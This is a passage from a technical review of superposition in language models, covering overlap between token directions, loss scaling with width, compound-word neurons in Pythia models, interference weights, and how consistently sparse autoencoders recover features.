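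By the earlier calculation, a frequent feature with values of ordinary size adds no more interference than one extra active feature. A frequent feature with large values can interfere more, and the toy models suggest that it should get its own dimensions. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that about 40% of the dense latents in the last layer read substantially from the ten directions to which the model's output layer is least sensitive. These directions account for much of the length of the activation vector but have little direct effect on next-token prediction. At least one pair of latents affects the prediction indirectly, by changing how the model rescales its activations and therefore the confidence of the prediction. Large signals in these directions should interfere little with the scores of individual tokens, although Sun and colleagues did not measure that interference.

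### Overlap and loss against width

Overlaps between feature directions are easier to study than feature activity, because a language model's weights contain some directions explicitly. The last layer, the language model head, has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. It scores each token by the dot product of that token's direction with the activations. These scores are projection readouts, which then pass through a softmax. Tokens far outnumber dimensions, so many of the directions have to overlap.

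Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured these overlaps in four families of models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature. Every token's vector had nonzero length. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were noisy and the researchers did not fit a line to them.

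Liu and colleagues connect superposition to the finding that larger language models have a lower loss. In a version of the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, they gave features unequal frequencies and added a training term that either shrank all the feature directions or pulled their lengths towards 1. When the directions shrank, the model represented only the most frequent features. Its loss came from the features it dropped, and how fast the loss fell with the model's width, m, depended on how the frequencies were distributed. When the model represented all the features, the loss fell approximately as 1/m for three very different distributions, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. Liu and colleagues explain this by the overlaps between directions, since a typical overlap of 1/√m causes a squared error proportional to 1/m.

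To see whether language models behave the same way, they fitted the models' losses with the formula

loss = C/m^a + a constant

using a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and test text. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for another family, Chinchilla, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are near 1, but 1 lies outside both margins.

The overlap measurement is weak evidence of whether training arranged the directions to reduce interference, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the Welch bound allows almost nothing lower when tokens far outnumber dimensions. A result near 1/m is evidence against heavy clustering or a large shared component, since either would have raised the average. The head also contains only readout directions. The activations that reach it may not be sums of token directions, so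 its overlaps may differ from those between feature directions in earlier layers.

The losses don't isolate the effect of interference either, since the wider models were usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that limited depth and limited width add similar amounts to the loss, because model builders balance the two reasonably well. That is plausible, but the exponent then reflects both limits. Liu and colleagues could change the amount of superposition at a fixed width in the toy model, but they did not do this in the language models, so the fit shows only that interference could explain the losses.

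### Compound words in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues studied features they could define without looking inside a network. They chose 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose two words mean something different together than apart. A language model receives "social" and "security" as separate tokens, so it has to detect that they form a unit. Common phrases far outnumber neurons, which makes them good candidates for superposition.

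The experiments used seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each compound word, Gurnee and colleagues compared neuron activations on the full phrase with activations on word pairs that shared only its first or second word. They trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons, often just one. For every compound word, they found many neurons that each separated the phrase almost perfectly from the partial matches.

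On ordinary text, the same neurons also responded to many other things. In a sample of 300 million tokens, one neuron in the smallest model fired on "prime factors", the fragment "International Coven", and many other unrelated phrases. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". A small sample can therefore miss a rare feature completely, even one that activates the neuron more strongly than anything else.

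For "social security", they then added up the activations of three neurons in the same layer. Other phrases could activate one of the three neurons even more strongly than "social security" did, but hardly any activated all three. The sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the text. This sum is a projection readout with equal weights on the three neurons, and it works on real text even though each neuron also responds to other features.

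Two-word phrases are the easiest case for superposition. They are mutually exclusive, so interference from several phrases never adds up, and they are close to binary, so a threshold works well. Clean readouts for these phrases give little reason to expect equally clean readouts for features that come in degrees or often appear together.

A good score from a classifier that uses several neurons does not always mean superposition. A classifier for living female soccer players could combine one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer, even if unrelated features share none of these neurons. This explanation is less likely for the compound words, because individual neurons clearly responded to unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the 50 best neurons with the 50 best directions from a randomly rotated set of axes. The neurons detected the phrases better, so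 the polysemantic responses did not come only from measuring along arbitrary axes.

The weights provide separate evidence. The circle construction described earlier needs large input weights and strongly negative biases. When Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the two for every neuron, the products were unusually negative in the early layers of all seven models, as the construction predicts. Later layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single broad feature, such as French text. Turning off one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest, with little effect on other text. The toy models would suggest a dedicated neuron for French because the feature is active throughout a French document, although Gurnee and colleagues say they can't rule out that such neurons also represent rare features.

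Later work by Korznikov and colleagues is a reason for caution about any study that searches a large pool for good detectors. In their tests, latents with random directions detected broad concepts as well as trained ones did, probably because some of the tens of thousands of latents match a concept by chance. The comparison with rotated axes partly reduces this concern for the compound words, because random directions had the same chance to succeed.

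### Interference weights

Overlapping feature directions also affect the connections between layers. Suppose a layer passes all its features on unchanged. The effective connection from feature j to feature i is then the dot product of i's readout direction with j's feature direction. Ideally it would be 1 when i and j are the same feature and 0 otherwise, but when directions overlap, the connections between different features are rarely exactly 0. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these unwanted connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They describe the note as preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

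Sparsity explains why a network can work despite having so many interference weights. In the example with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, each feature has one real incoming connection of size 1 and 9,999 interference weights of about 0.03. The squared interference weights add up to about 10, compared with 1 for the real connection. But on an input with ten active features, only about ten of the interference weights carry any signal, and together they typically change the readout by 0.1. Inspecting the weights therefore reveals thousands of links between unrelated features, most of which have no effect on any given input. An attacker may still be able to exploit these links, as in the adversarial experiments.

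Olah and colleagues looked for ways to tell real connections from interference weights in a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They removed each weight in turn and measured the change in the loss. They also trained a second model from a different random start. The real connections were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other.

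Some of the same group had earlier seen similar patterns in the connections from autoencoder latents to output tokens in a one-layer language model. The similarity suggests that real models have interference weights too, but it is not a direct measurement. One latent in the language model responds to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Its real connections and apparent interference weights overlapped in size, unlike those in the simplest toy model, so discarding all the small connections would remove some real ones. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a more complex toy model, in which 128 features share 16 dimensions and the layer has to compute a random set of connections between them.

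Removing connections one at a time is impractical for large models, since ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues therefore tried measures that need less computation and take the data into account, such as how often a connection has an effect or how large its average effect is. In the toy models, some of these measures looked promising for finding the connections that affect the loss most.

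### Features that reappear across autoencoders

If a network is built from a fixed set of sparse features, different autoencoders should find many of the same ones. Peng and colleagues turned this idea into a theory of "atomic" features. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of a few feature directions with nonnegative values, and that any small set of directions is far from linearly dependent. If the inputs also include rich enough combinations of features, they prove that no other set of directions describes the activations as efficiently. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many directions to describe some inputs.

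Peng and colleagues also prove that an autoencoder with too few latents should recover the most common features first, as long as its sparsity is set appropriately. This guarantee can be weak. If a feature's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power −1.2, the guarantee covers only about seven features for a dictionary of 131,072 latents, up to a constant factor, although the autoencoder recovered far more in simulations. Their predictions are more useful, because they could test them on two text-embedding models, with 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions.

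About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger autoencoders. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. For PCA directions, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

These matches are hard to explain if the directions stay near their random starting points. If two directions start at unrelated random points and each moves towards the same feature until its cosine with its starting point is 0.8, each has a component of about 0.6 along the feature. Their cosine with each other is then about 0.36, far below 0.7. So if the starting points were independent, most of the matched directions must have moved further than Korznikov and colleagues' baseline allowed. Still, Peng and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that autoencoders can learn different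 features when only the random seed changes, and the stable features tend to be the common ones.

The third test used features with known labels: the first letters of words, places, and biological species. For each label, Peng and colleagues picked the latent and threshold that detected it best, then scored them on new examples. Detection generally improved with the size of the autoencoder and was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents, for both broad categories and their subcategories. Some broad categories became harder to detect at intermediate sizes and then recovered. For words beginning with "a", this dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders were allowed as many active latents as the largest. This shows that the number of active latents affects which features an autoencoder finds.

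### Curved and multidimensional features

All these methods look for separate features, each with a fixed direction, but some of what they find could have a different structure. The month of the year, for example, might be a single feature with two coordinates that place it on a circle. Prieto and colleagues found such a circle in a model trained on word occurrences. Twelve month latents in that plane would look like twelve features sharing two dimensions, but the network could equally be storing one two-dimensional feature without interference.

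The difference would be hard to detect with an autoencoder. Seven evenly spaced directions are enough to give every point on a circle a cosine of at least 0.9 with one of them. A larger autoencoder could use more latents to divide the same circle into smaller arcs, even though the network had gained no features. The number of directions needed for a given accuracy grows quickly with the dimension of the curved surface.

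The two interpretations predict different vectors for some inputs. If the months are separate features that add up, a text about both January and February should produce the sum of two vectors 30 degrees apart, which is 1.93 times as long as either one. If the month is a position on a circle, a date between the two should produce a vector of ordinary length that points between them.

The matches that Peng and colleagues found are evidence against the view that all latents are arbitrary pieces of smooth surfaces, because such pieces would be unlikely to fall in the same places each time. But if the data cluster at certain points on a curve, as they might at the twelve months, autoencoders would repeatedly find the same directions even though the underlying feature is curved.

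Directions may also lack a fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues describe pairs of dense latents that seem to track whichever topics are present in a text. In one text, a pair switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another between healthcare and a press conference. Pushing the activations along one of these directions changed how the model continued the text. Another language model then compared the continuations with examples of the latent's activity. For the pairs that responded best, it rated only 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues say they can't rule out that the latents track a general property that is hard to describe. If the meaning does depend on the text, a later layer would need more than a single readout direction to distinguish which topic is active.

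### Measuring interference directly

A direct test of the sparsity argument would need features that researchers can identify from the input alone, a count of how many are active together, and the error of each readout. The labelled categories of Peng and colleagues meet part of this need, because they measure detection without relying on the autoencoder to define the features. But the comparisons vary the size of the autoencoder, not the number of other features active on the same input. The compound-word experiments also test the readout of a known feature without counting the other active features. Autoencoders do provide such a count, but only for latents whose number the researcher has set.

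With reliable labels, one could estimate a readout direction from some texts and plot its squared error on other texts against the number of active features. For independent features with random directions, the points should follow a straight line with slope s²/m. However, someone would have to label nearly every active feature, because unlabelled ones add noise too.

A test with two features would need much less. Researchers could take pairs of English texts that differ only in whether they mention a dog, and compare their readouts along the direction for French. Most other features would be the same in both texts, so their interference would cancel. The remaining difference should equal the overlap between the French readout direction and the dog direction, multiplied by the value of the dog feature. If the predicted differences did not appear across many pairs, either the estimated directions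 or the additive model would be wrong.
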